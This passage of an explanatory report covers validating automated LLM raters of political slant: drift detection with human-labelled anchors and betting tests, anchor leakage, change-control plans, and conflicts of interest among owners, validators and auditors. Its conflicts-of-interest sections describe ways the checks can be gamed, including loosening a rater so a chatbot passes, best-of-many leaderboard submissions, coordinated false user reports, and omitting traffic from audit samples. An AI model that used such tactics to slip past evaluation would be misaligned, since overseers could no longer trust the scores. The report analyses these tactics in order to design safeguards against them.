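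The main objection is that agreement across camps is an unreliable test of truth, because both camps may share a mistake or one may reject something true. A rater tuned only on corrections that both sides accept would also learn little about the most divisive topics, where few corrections would qualify. Finally, a model with a single viewpoint dimension accounts for only the largest division among its users. It could treat left and right equally and still be unfair to a small party whose supporters rarely vote on corrections.

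The objection is weaker for political slant than for accuracy. Whether a reply treats both sides fairly depends partly on how it looks to each side, so Stray and colleagues chose questions of values for their study, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Labels that both camps accept are a reasonable standard for a rater of slant, if the people who supply them did not help tune the rater. For a rater of accuracy, someone still has to check the facts, including those that one camp disputes.

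## Detecting drift and deciding when to validate again

Even with good labels, validation only measures the error rates of one version of the rater on replies from one period. A month later, the developer may have retuned the rater, and the chatbot may have changed too. The old error rates are useful only if somebody can tell whether they still apply.

### Four reasons for a changed score

Suppose the rater in the running example flagged 25% of a chatbot's replies last month and flags 30% this month. The table gives four possible causes that would each produce this rise. It assumes that half of last month's questions were about contested topics, and that the chatbot slants 50% of its replies on those topics and 10% of its other replies.

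| Cause | What happened | Verdicts on old replies | Flagged share within each topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot changed | It now slants 40% of its replies, up from 30% | Same | Changed |
| The developer retuned the rater | Sensitivity is now 0.72 and specificity 0.88 | Changed | Changed |
| The model beneath the rater changed | Sensitivity is now 0.65 and specificity 0.85 | Changed | Changed |
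| The mix of questions changed | Three quarters are now about contested topics | Same | Same |

Only the second and third causes are drift, a change over time in how the rater scores the same items. To detect drift, a developer can have the rater repeatedly score an anchor set, a fixed collection of replies with fixed human labels. If its verdicts change, the rater has changed. If they don't, the developer can look at each topic separately. In the last row, the rater still flags 35% of replies on contested topics and 15% of the rest, so the chatbot is behaving as before.

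A release log shows when the developer retuned the rater, but it may not show when the underlying model changed. Many raters run on a model that another company hosts and can update without notice. *EPC* (2026), a proposed protocol for studying how raters influence AI agents, therefore requires researchers to record the rater's model version, access point and date of measurement. It warns that measurements can go out of date within weeks, but the table rows it cites as evidence of a change in GPT-4o compare GPT-4o with a different model. If a retuning and a model update happen together, the developer can run the old instructions on the new model to separate their effects.

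### A running test on human-labelled anchors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to monitor continuously for drift and determine whether the rater or the evaluated system caused it. The paper is a single-author preprint and tests the method on simulated streams of items, not on a live product.

The method starts with an ordinary monitor. A cheap rater scores every item, a stronger and more expensive one scores a sample, and an alarm goes off if quality appears to have fallen. This alarm could mean that the product got worse or that the strong rater became stricter. Li adds a second monitor to tell these apart:

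1. Before monitoring begins, set aside a group of items with human labels. The main experiments use 200.
2. Have the strong rater score all of them, and record the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
3. During monitoring, pick a random anchor after every fifth item and have the current strong rater score it again.
4. Test continuously whether the average gap has moved up or down.

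Changes to the product can't affect this second monitor, because the anchors and their labels never change.

The test in step 4 works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the rater has got worse. In the running example, the rater was originally wrong about 19% of replies. For each rescored anchor, the gambler's money changes as follows:

- The rater is wrong: multiply by 1.81
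- The rater is right: multiply by 0.81
- Average if the error rate is still 19%: 0.19 × 1.81 + 0.81 × 0.81 = 1.00

If the rater hasn't changed, the bet is fair, and the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality implies that someone who makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. An alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the developer checks. If the error rate rises to 30%, the money grows by about 3% per anchor on average, and it typically reaches $20 after about 100 anchors.

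Li's version adjusts the size of each bet using earlier results, which keeps the bets fair as long as it sets each one before the next score arrives. It also runs a separate bet for each scoring criterion and direction of error (too lenient or too strict). Five criteria give ten bets, so an overall false-alarm limit of 10% requires an alarm threshold of $100.

Conventional tests give too many false alarms under this kind of constant checking. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the overall chance grows when someone repeats it after every new score. Li ran a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchors in streams where nothing changed. It gave a false alarm on 75% of them, compared with 2 of 60 for the betting test. Li calls the rolling z-test the industry default without citing evidence, but anyone who watches a dashboard and reacts to the first significant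 dip is doing something similar.

### Who gets the blame

Under Li's rule, the developer attributes a change in scores to the rater if only the anchor alarm goes off, and to the system if only the main alarm does. If both go off, the developer attributes the change to the rater when the anchor alarm came first or followed the main alarm within a set number of items, called the guard window. The rule includes this window because a stricter rater also lowers the scores on ordinary items, so the main alarm may go off first. A wider window gives the anchor alarm more time to go off, but the developer has to wait longer before attributing the change to the system.

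Li tested this on 1,498 chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which people had rated on five criteria, and on a similar number of summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change introduced after the first 300. Li repeated every condition 60 times. The strong rater was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first experiment, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which generally gave slightly higher scores. The anchor test detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. Detection took about 500 items on HelpSteer2, or about 100 rescored anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every twentieth item, the test detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

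The perfect score needs some qualification. In a separate comparison of detection methods, the same test detected the change in 58 of 60 runs (97%). In the other two, it probably raised a false alarm before the change, which the first count treats as a detection. Li also describes the swap as a silent version update, but it replaced a model from Google's Pro line with one from its Flash line, which may be a bigger change than a routine update. The rule never attributed the change to the system in these runs, but Li acknowledges that this result is partly built in, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient rater raises them.

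The second experiment was a harder test of the rule. Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when torn. In half of the 120 runs on HelpSteer2 the evaluated system got worse as well. With a guard window of 300 items, the rule blamed the rater in 110 runs and the system in the other 10. With a window of 50, it wrongly blamed the system in 29. On TL;DR, where the strict prompt lowered scores more, it blamed the rater in all 120 runs with the wider window. (The abstract gives this as 240 of 240, which doesn't match the paper's own table.)

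"Correct" has a limited meaning in the runs where both the rater and the product changed. The rule attributes the alarms to the rater whenever both go off close together, so it doesn't show whether the product also got worse. Li reasons that nobody should trust the main alarm until they have recalibrated the rater. That is sensible, but a team that takes "the rater changed" to mean "the product is fine" could miss a real decline.

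A developer also has to pay for enough anchors. In a simulation with a large artificial shift, the rule misattributed 48 of 60 rater changes to the system on HelpSteer2, and 58 of 60 on TL;DR, when it used the smaller and slower anchor set. A sparse anchor set can be worse than none because it gives a confident wrong answer. The recommended setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong rater score everything, and anchors account for 20 of those percentage points.

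The test tracks the average gap between verdicts and labels, in which misses and false alarms cancel out. This weakness matters especially for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the rater's sensitivity falls from 0.60 to 0.46 and its specificity from 0.90 to 0.84. It still flags 25% of a representative anchor set, so the average gap is unchanged even though accuracy has fallen from 81% to 73%. Running separate tests on slanted and unslanted anchors would reveal both declines.

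### When the rater is supposed to change

Li's test checks for any change in the rater, and a rater that learns from user feedback changes with each retuning. Suppose a new version catches 60 of the 120 slanted replies that the old one missed, and nothing else changes. It now flags 31% of the anchors, up from 25%, so the test may well raise an alarm even though the rater has clearly improved.

The developer should instead test whether the rater's error against human labels stays within a set tolerance. The betting test needs only a small change for this. If the developer accepts an error rate of up to 24%, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1.76 when the rater is wrong and by 0.76 when it is right. At an error rate of exactly 24% this is a fair bet, and at any lower rate the gambler loses money on average, so improvements don't set off the alarm. It is better to set separate tolerances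 for sensitivity and specificity, and for the differences between left-leaning and right-leaning replies. The earlier rater that became biased by learning from mostly left-wing users would have passed a test with a single tolerance for total error.

The original test is still useful between releases. If the rater's verdicts on the anchors change even though nobody has retuned it since the last baseline, the underlying model has probably changed. The developer can therefore run both tests, one for any change since the latest release and one for error above the agreed limit.

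The absence of a drift alarm doesn't prove that the rater is within tolerance, so before releasing a new version, the developer should test whether it isn't much worse. This is a non-inferiority test, a one-sided version of the equivalence test for neutrality. If sensitivity is still 0.60, showing that it is above 0.55 takes about 610 slanted replies, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of passing a rater whose sensitivity is exactly 0.55. Finding that many slanted replies means labelling about 2,000 random ones. Rescoring the same 200 anchors more often doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for those 200 more precise.

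Comparing the old and new versions on the same replies is cheaper, since most verdicts will be the same. Suppose the two versions are equally sensitive, and on 10% of slanted replies one is right and the other wrong:

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 250 slanted replies

This would take about 820 random replies instead of 2,000.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Under the plan they had agreed beforehand, neither sensitivity nor specificity could fall by more than 10 percentage points.

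| | Old version | New version | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The new version passed easily, since both intervals lie well above −10. The results don't establish that it is better, because both intervals include zero. The margin is generous, since it would allow sensitivity to fall from 41% to 32%. However, the plan also required the new version to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the original patients isn't a new independent validation.

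They compared the new version with the one that regulators had originally authorised, which avoids the small losses that can add up when each version is compared only with the one before. With 250 slanted replies and a 5-point margin, a rater that is 2 points less sensitive than its predecessor would pass about 44% of the time. If five such releases passed in a row, sensitivity would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

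### How anchors fail

Anchors stop working if they leak into the tuning data. Suppose a rater memorises the labels of half its anchors while its true accuracy falls from 81% to 71%. It will be right on 85.5% of the anchors, so it will seem to have improved. Leaks can be accidental. An anchor may have started as an ordinary reply that users reacted to, or someone may have added it to the prompt as a good example. Choosing between versions by their anchor scores also makes those scores gradually less reliable, as with any reused test set.

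Anchors that share questions with the tuning data can make a rater look better than it is, even if the rater was never tuned on the anchor replies themselves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested fine-tuned raters on new answers, some to questions the raters had trained on and some to unfamiliar questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons on maths problems, the raters did worse on the unfamiliar questions, by as much as 10.2 points.

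To check for a leak, the developer can label a new random sample and compare the rater's accuracy on it with its accuracy on the anchors. A large gap suggests that the anchors have leaked or that they no longer resemble live replies.

The second possibility is likely as chatbots improve. In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues trained nine raters, using three open-weight models and three fine-tuning methods. Each rater was shown a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. The researchers counted its choice only if it was the same in both orders. The raters trained on answers from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of the maths problems, then judged answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%.

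All nine raters were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The mismatch between training and test data seems to be at least part of the problem, even if the stronger models' answers are also harder to judge. When the researchers trained raters on those answers instead, eight of the nine did better on them than on the weaker models' answers. This retraining improved accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and changed accuracy on the weaker models' answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

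Singh and colleagues also continued training three of the old raters on the newer answers. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 5.5 points to 2.9 for one rater, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another, and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the third. A developer may therefore not need to train a new rater from scratch for each generation of chatbots.

The experiment only roughly simulates the passage of time. One of the "older" models came out a month after two of the "newer" ones, so the experiment tests differences in strength more than age. All the models are from 2024 or early 2025, and maths problems have clear answers, unlike questions of political slant. Still, there is no obvious reason why a rater of slant would avoid the same problem.

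If a new chatbot slants its replies as often as the old one but more subtly, the rater flags fewer of them. An anchor set can't reveal this failure, because neither the anchors nor the rater has changed. The developer sees no drift and concludes that the chatbot has improved.

The remedy is to keep adding newly labelled live replies and retiring old anchors. For example, a developer with 200 anchors could replace 50 every three months. The same version of the rater should score both the outgoing and incoming anchors, so that a change of anchors doesn't look like drift in the rater. Retired anchors can then go into the tuning data. It also helps to have people relabel a few old anchors without seeing the original labels, since reviewers' standards can shift as they see new kinds of reply. Li also recommends refreshing the labels periodically for this reason.

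Anchors also need to cover every kind of item the rater scores. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a rater's agreement with a benchmark can hold steady while its verdicts shift in another domain.

### Freeze, revalidate or agree changes in advance

The simplest policy is to freeze the rater after its first validation, including its model, instructions and stored examples. This makes scores from different months easier to compare and requires no new tests of the rater. But the developer gives up any improvement from user feedback and has to keep an old model running, which may be impossible if another company hosts it. A frozen rater can also get worse without changing, as the shelf-life experiment suggests. Medical AI has the same problem. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, products on the market are generally locked after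 authorisation, but the US database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because such decline isn't a reportable event.

A second policy is to validate every release. This catches bad updates before they reach users, but by the estimates above it needs roughly 800 to 2,000 newly labelled replies each time. With three labels per reply and monthly releases, that is about 30,000 to 72,000 human judgments a year. The expense encourages developers to release less often or to reuse old labels. Also, if each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version, a developer who submits ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The policy also misses changes in the model between releases, so it still needs anchors.

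The third policy is to agree in advance which changes are allowed and how to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical AI with "predetermined change control plans". Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. The agency explained what they should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the FDA's current edition dates from August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but it recommends three parts:

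- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the original product. The manufacturer can then make any change that follows the plan without applying again. A plan can cover software that updates itself, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The test data should be independent of the data used for training and tuning, and generally come from different sites.

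According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, European law similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, normally unless the provider defined the change at the first assessment. The law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, so a provider could write a plan broad enough to permit almost any change.

For a rater of political slant, a plan might let the developer add corrected examples and reword instructions. Each new version would have to stay within 5 points of the original rater's sensitivity and specificity, measured separately on left-leaning and right-leaning replies. The plan would require full validation for a new underlying model, definition of slant, language or generation of chatbots, and also after an anchor alarm or a set time since the last full test.

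| Policy | Main cost | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze the rater | No improvement from feedback, and an old model to maintain | Errors can grow as chatbots change |
| Validate each release | Hundreds or thousands of new labels each time | The underlying model can change between releases |
| Agree changes in advance | Writing and reviewing the plan, then testing each change | Changes that nobody foresaw, and vague plans |

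The third policy suits a rater that learns from users, because it lets routine tuning continue within limits. Each change still needs a test against human labels, so the policy mainly removes the outside review of every update. Fibresolve's developers saved more work by testing the new version on their existing patients, but a developer who tunes a rater every week would soon make a fixed test set unreliable by reusing it so often. Freezing is still better during a comparison of chatbots, because changing the rater halfway through could favour whichever chatbot it scored later.

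## Conflicts of interest and who should do the checking

A plan with fixed pass marks still leaves decisions to people, who have to choose the replies for a test, define slant, and judge whether a change to the rater is big enough to need full validation. Anyone who makes decisions like these and has a stake in the result has a conflict of interest.

A stake in the result doesn't prove bias, since a company may test its own chatbot scrupulously. Labellers with nothing to gain may also be careless. But readers rarely see the decisions behind a published score, so they usually can't tell whether a company was scrupulous or made every close call in its own favour.

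### When the rater's owner also makes a chatbot

OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own models to score their own chatbots for political bias. A company that does this can favour its own chatbot through its choice of instructions, even if the rater follows the published instructions faithfully. Suppose a company drafts ten equally sensible sets of instructions, and the gap between its chatbot's score and a rival's varies across the sets with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company adopts the set that suits its own chatbot best, it gains about 3 points on average (1.54 standard deviations).

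The same issue arises outside politics with an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic gives the caveat that its own models made the ratings.

It isn't clear whether a high or a low figure would benefit Anthropic more. A high figure is good advertising for Claude and supports the argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the industry should slow down. But it could also attract regulation that costs the company money.

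The February figure is some evidence that false alarms were rare at that point. If each piece of work gets a yes-or-no rating, and the rater wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the index would have shown about 5% in February even if Claude had led nothing. It showed less than 1%. The rater could still have made more mistakes in August if people and Claude were sharing more of the work, making it harder to tell who had led it.

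Anthropic's June report *When AI Builds Itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's evidence without its records. The report's argument is a good reason to use company data, but outsiders could still label a random sample of it.

### When the evaluated developer pays

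A company that sells ratings has a reason to keep its customers happy. Suppose a developer can earn a certificate only if the rater flags fewer than 20% of its chatbot's replies. The rater in the running example flags 25%, so the chatbot fails. The rating company could then make the rater slightly less likely to flag any given reply.

| | Original setting | More lenient setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
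| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Flagged share | 25% | 17% |
| Agreement with the truth | 81% | 80% |

The same chatbot now passes, and the rater's agreement with the truth has fallen by only one point. The rating company could present the new setting as a response to complaints about false alarms. A developer can get a similar result from honest rating companies by hiring several and publishing only the best score.

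Developers can also gain an advantage without paying. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by users' votes, and companies care a great deal about small differences in score. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI and Google were within 9 points of each other.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had an undisclosed policy of letting some companies test several private versions of a model and withdraw scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, as it does with a reused test set. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average.

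The large companies also had much more of the data. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the leading academic and non-profit laboratories. To test how the data affected performance, the researchers fine-tuned models on varying proportions of it with a fixed training budget. A moderate amount improved performance on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena questions, by an estimated 112%, but did little for other tasks. ArenaHard uses an LLM rater in place of human votes, so the gain on the live site may differ.

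LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the study contained factual errors. It also said that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that a developer who submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores is too high even if everyone is free to submit 27 models. To fix that, the site could count only votes that users cast after a developer has settled on its final version.

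### When users or validators have a stake

Users who give feedback may want one side to win. In the running example, users sent only 12 reports of slanted replies that the rater had missed. A party's supporters could double that number with 12 false reports about replies that seemed to help their opponents. A developer who trusted the reports would tune the rater to flag more replies of that kind. The rater would also look worse than it is, because its estimated sensitivity after weighting would fall from 0.60 to 0.47.

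Most partisan users probably report what they sincerely see, but a developer can't easily tell them apart from an organised campaign. Giving credit only for corrections that both camps accept makes it harder for one camp to run such a campaign.

A validator who has no stake in the chatbots may still depend on the rater's owner for access, data or fees. An owner who supplies the test replies can change the result by choosing which replies to include, without altering any labels. Suppose slanted replies are split equally between familiar and new topics, and the rater catches 75% of those on familiar topics and 45% of those on new ones. Its overall sensitivity is 60%, but a validator who receives only replies on familiar topics will report 75%.

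Fees are more likely to affect how the validator reports the results. A validator who hopes for another contract may describe a failure as "an area for improvement", or let the owner decide whether to publish.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

There is good evidence from pollution control that these arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different system over two years. They selected 233 of 473 plants at random and changed the rules for them:

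- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants no longer paid them directly.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random selection of plants and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the original system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Duflo and colleagues found that the plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

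Plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, so the rules very likely caused the difference in reporting. But most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. For example, paying auditors from a central pool might have achieved little if nobody had checked their readings.

The experiment applies only partly to automated raters. A second team can measure the same chimney and get a reading that hardly depends on opinion, but even honest people label political slant differently, so one disagreement with a validator's label means little. The second team would have to check whether the validator's labels tend to favor the rater. Suppose it relabels 200 replies and disagrees with the validator on 30. If the validator's labels made the rater look better in about half of those cases and worse in the rest, that would suggest ordinary noise.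 If they made it look better in 25, the validator would need to explain why.

Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and few people have audited AI systems. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the plants, whereas a poor result for a rater of slant may bring only bad publicity. Dishonest auditing was also so common in Gujarat that there was a lot of room for improvement. Nobody has measured how often validators of AI raters skew their results, so the benefit for AI raters could be much smaller.

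Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy, since they don't require a new institution. It would also be simple to check rater results for the kind of clustering seen in readings just below the legal limit. If many raters from different owners pass a 5-point margin with gaps of 4.8 or 4.9, someone should re-examine how the owners and validators arrived at those figures.

### What current rules and pledges cover

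US bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for years, because banks rely on models to make loans and estimate losses. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, generally called for validators who had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Three agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

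The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, but treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for not following the guidance.

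The guidance describes user feedback as helpful in developing models. For validation, it recommends checks such as comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. That distinction would be useful for raters that learn from users, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so the guidance doesn't cover a rater built on an LLM. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the agencies plan to request information about both kinds of AI model.

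In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

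Developers will still choose and pay their auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's original system. A ban on payment for good results removes the most direct incentive, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Developers can also forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes, and can redact the report before publishing it or sending it to the state. The law firm DLA Piper points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

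The Illinois audits concern the plans that developers must publish for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An auditor might look at an automated rater if a developer had used one to test for these risks. But the audit provisions don't mention raters or require anyone to measure their error rates, and the audits don't cover raters of political slant.

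California has focused on the auditors. Its governor signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One of them creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls and systems that companies use to comply with state law.

These auditors can't assess anything that they materially designed, built or operated for the client. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for its subject as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. Reasonable pay from the client doesn't count as a conflict by itself. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars this only while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead.

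AB 1405 is slightly more relevant to automated raters than the Illinois law. It requires auditors, when they register, to explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their methods. An auditor that claimed its automated rater was accurate would therefore have to give grounds, though it could redact trade secrets. The law doesn't set a standard for that evidence, and an audit of political neutrality would count only if it checked something that state law required.

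The other bill, SB 813, covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill became law, describes a commission that would set standards for AI auditors. Such a commission could require auditors to publish the measured error rates of any raters they use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made voluntary pledges. In September, Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that Amodei had promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

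According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have access like an employee's, check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Training often includes automated raters, so the evaluators could examine them, but the pledge as described doesn't mention raters or political neutrality. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary pledge at any time. Amodei (2026) later proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November.

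Permanent access makes evaluators less dependent on the company because they don't have to negotiate for data each time. But they may become dependent in another way if they come to see the company's staff as colleagues. Their independence also depends on who selects them, who pays them, and whether they can publish unfavorable results without the company's permission.

### The case for checking in-house

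A company that builds a rater has good reasons to do the validation itself. Its staff know how the rater works and where it tends to fail. They can read private conversations that the company may not be allowed to share, and they can test a new version as soon as it is ready. Outside expertise is also scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

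These advantages matter most for finding out why a rater fails. Outsiders can measure how often it fails without seeing its weights or instructions. Private conversations are a harder problem, but labellers can read them on the owner's premises after someone has removed names and other identifying details.

Expertise and access also don't help if nobody has to act on the findings. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company launched it anyway. By the bank supervisors' definition of effective challenge, the testers had the expertise but not enough influence.

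An outside firm isn't always more independent than an internal team. A small firm that earns half its income from one developer may find it harder to report a failure than an employee with a secure job and a separate manager. An internal team working to an agreed plan is probably better for routine updates, because the owner of a rater that changes every week can't wait for an outside review each time. Outside validation matters more when the owner wants to publish a ranking of chatbots or claim that the rater is neutral, because people who can't inspect the company's work have to rely on the result.

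### A division of labour

The table divides the work of checking a rater whose scores the public will see, so that no one with a stake in the result controls both the evidence and the decision.

| Task | Who does it | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define slant and set the pass marks | The owner proposes them, and the validator and people with different politics review them | Publication before anyone collects labels |
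| Draw the sample | The validator, from the owner's complete log | Planted prompts that should appear in the log |
| Label the replies | People hired by the validator, with different politics | They see neither the verdicts nor the chatbots' names |
| Hold the labels | The validator | The owner sees only totals while the labels are in use |
| Run the rater | The owner, using a fixed version | The owner hands over the verdicts before seeing any results |
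| Recheck the labels | A second team with no ties to the validator | Random selection of replies |
| Publish the results | The validator, on a date set in advance | The owner can correct errors and remove private text, but can't block publication |

An owner can most easily influence the result unnoticed through the sample. To check that the log is complete, the validator can send prompts to the chatbots through ordinary accounts and later look for them in the log. If the owner had left out a random 5% of the traffic, the chance of finding all 100 planted prompts would be only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). An owner might instead leave out one sensitive topic, so the validator should plant prompts on the topics most likely to cause embarrassment.

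If a rater is already in use, the owner doesn't need to rerun it, because the log contains the verdicts it gave before anyone knew which replies the validator would choose. For a new version, the owner can run the rater on the sampled replies and return the verdicts while the labels are still secret. The validator should include some replies twice to measure the rater's normal variation, and have the new version score some replies again after release. If the later verdicts differ from the earlier ones by more than that variation, the owner may have tested one version and released another.

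The developers of the evaluated chatbots should be able to read and challenge the definition of slant before the test starts. After the test they can appeal particular verdicts, but a successful appeal shouldn't change the published error rates unless the validator also checks a random sample of verdicts that nobody appealed. Otherwise the developers with the most staff would get the most corrections.

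The owner uses user feedback to tune the rater, but the validator doesn't treat it as evidence of accuracy. The validator can still use complaints to decide what to test. If many users say the rater misses sarcasm, for example, the validator can label an extra random sample of sarcastic replies and report those results separately.

The owner could pay the validator directly, but a pool funded by all the evaluated developers would be closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. A university, a standards body or a public agency could hold the money, assign validators at random from a list of qualified teams, and pay them a fixed fee. The developers would all still benefit from a lenient rater, so they shouldn't control the body that holds the money.

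Large companies can manage the labeling work. Detecting a 10-point gap in sensitivity takes 1,250 replies per chatbot, so six chatbots with three labels per reply would require 22,500 judgments, or 375 hours of work at one minute each. Checking for rare faults or making finer comparisons would take much more work.

A small company may not be able to afford all of this, and a team that uses a rater only to find faults in its own product doesn't need it. A cheaper option is for two companies to label random samples of each other's replies, each keeping its labels secret until the other's rater has judged the same replies. The companies shouldn't be competitors, since each would then have a reason to make the other's rater look bad. They also shouldn't agree, even tacitly, to be generous to each other.
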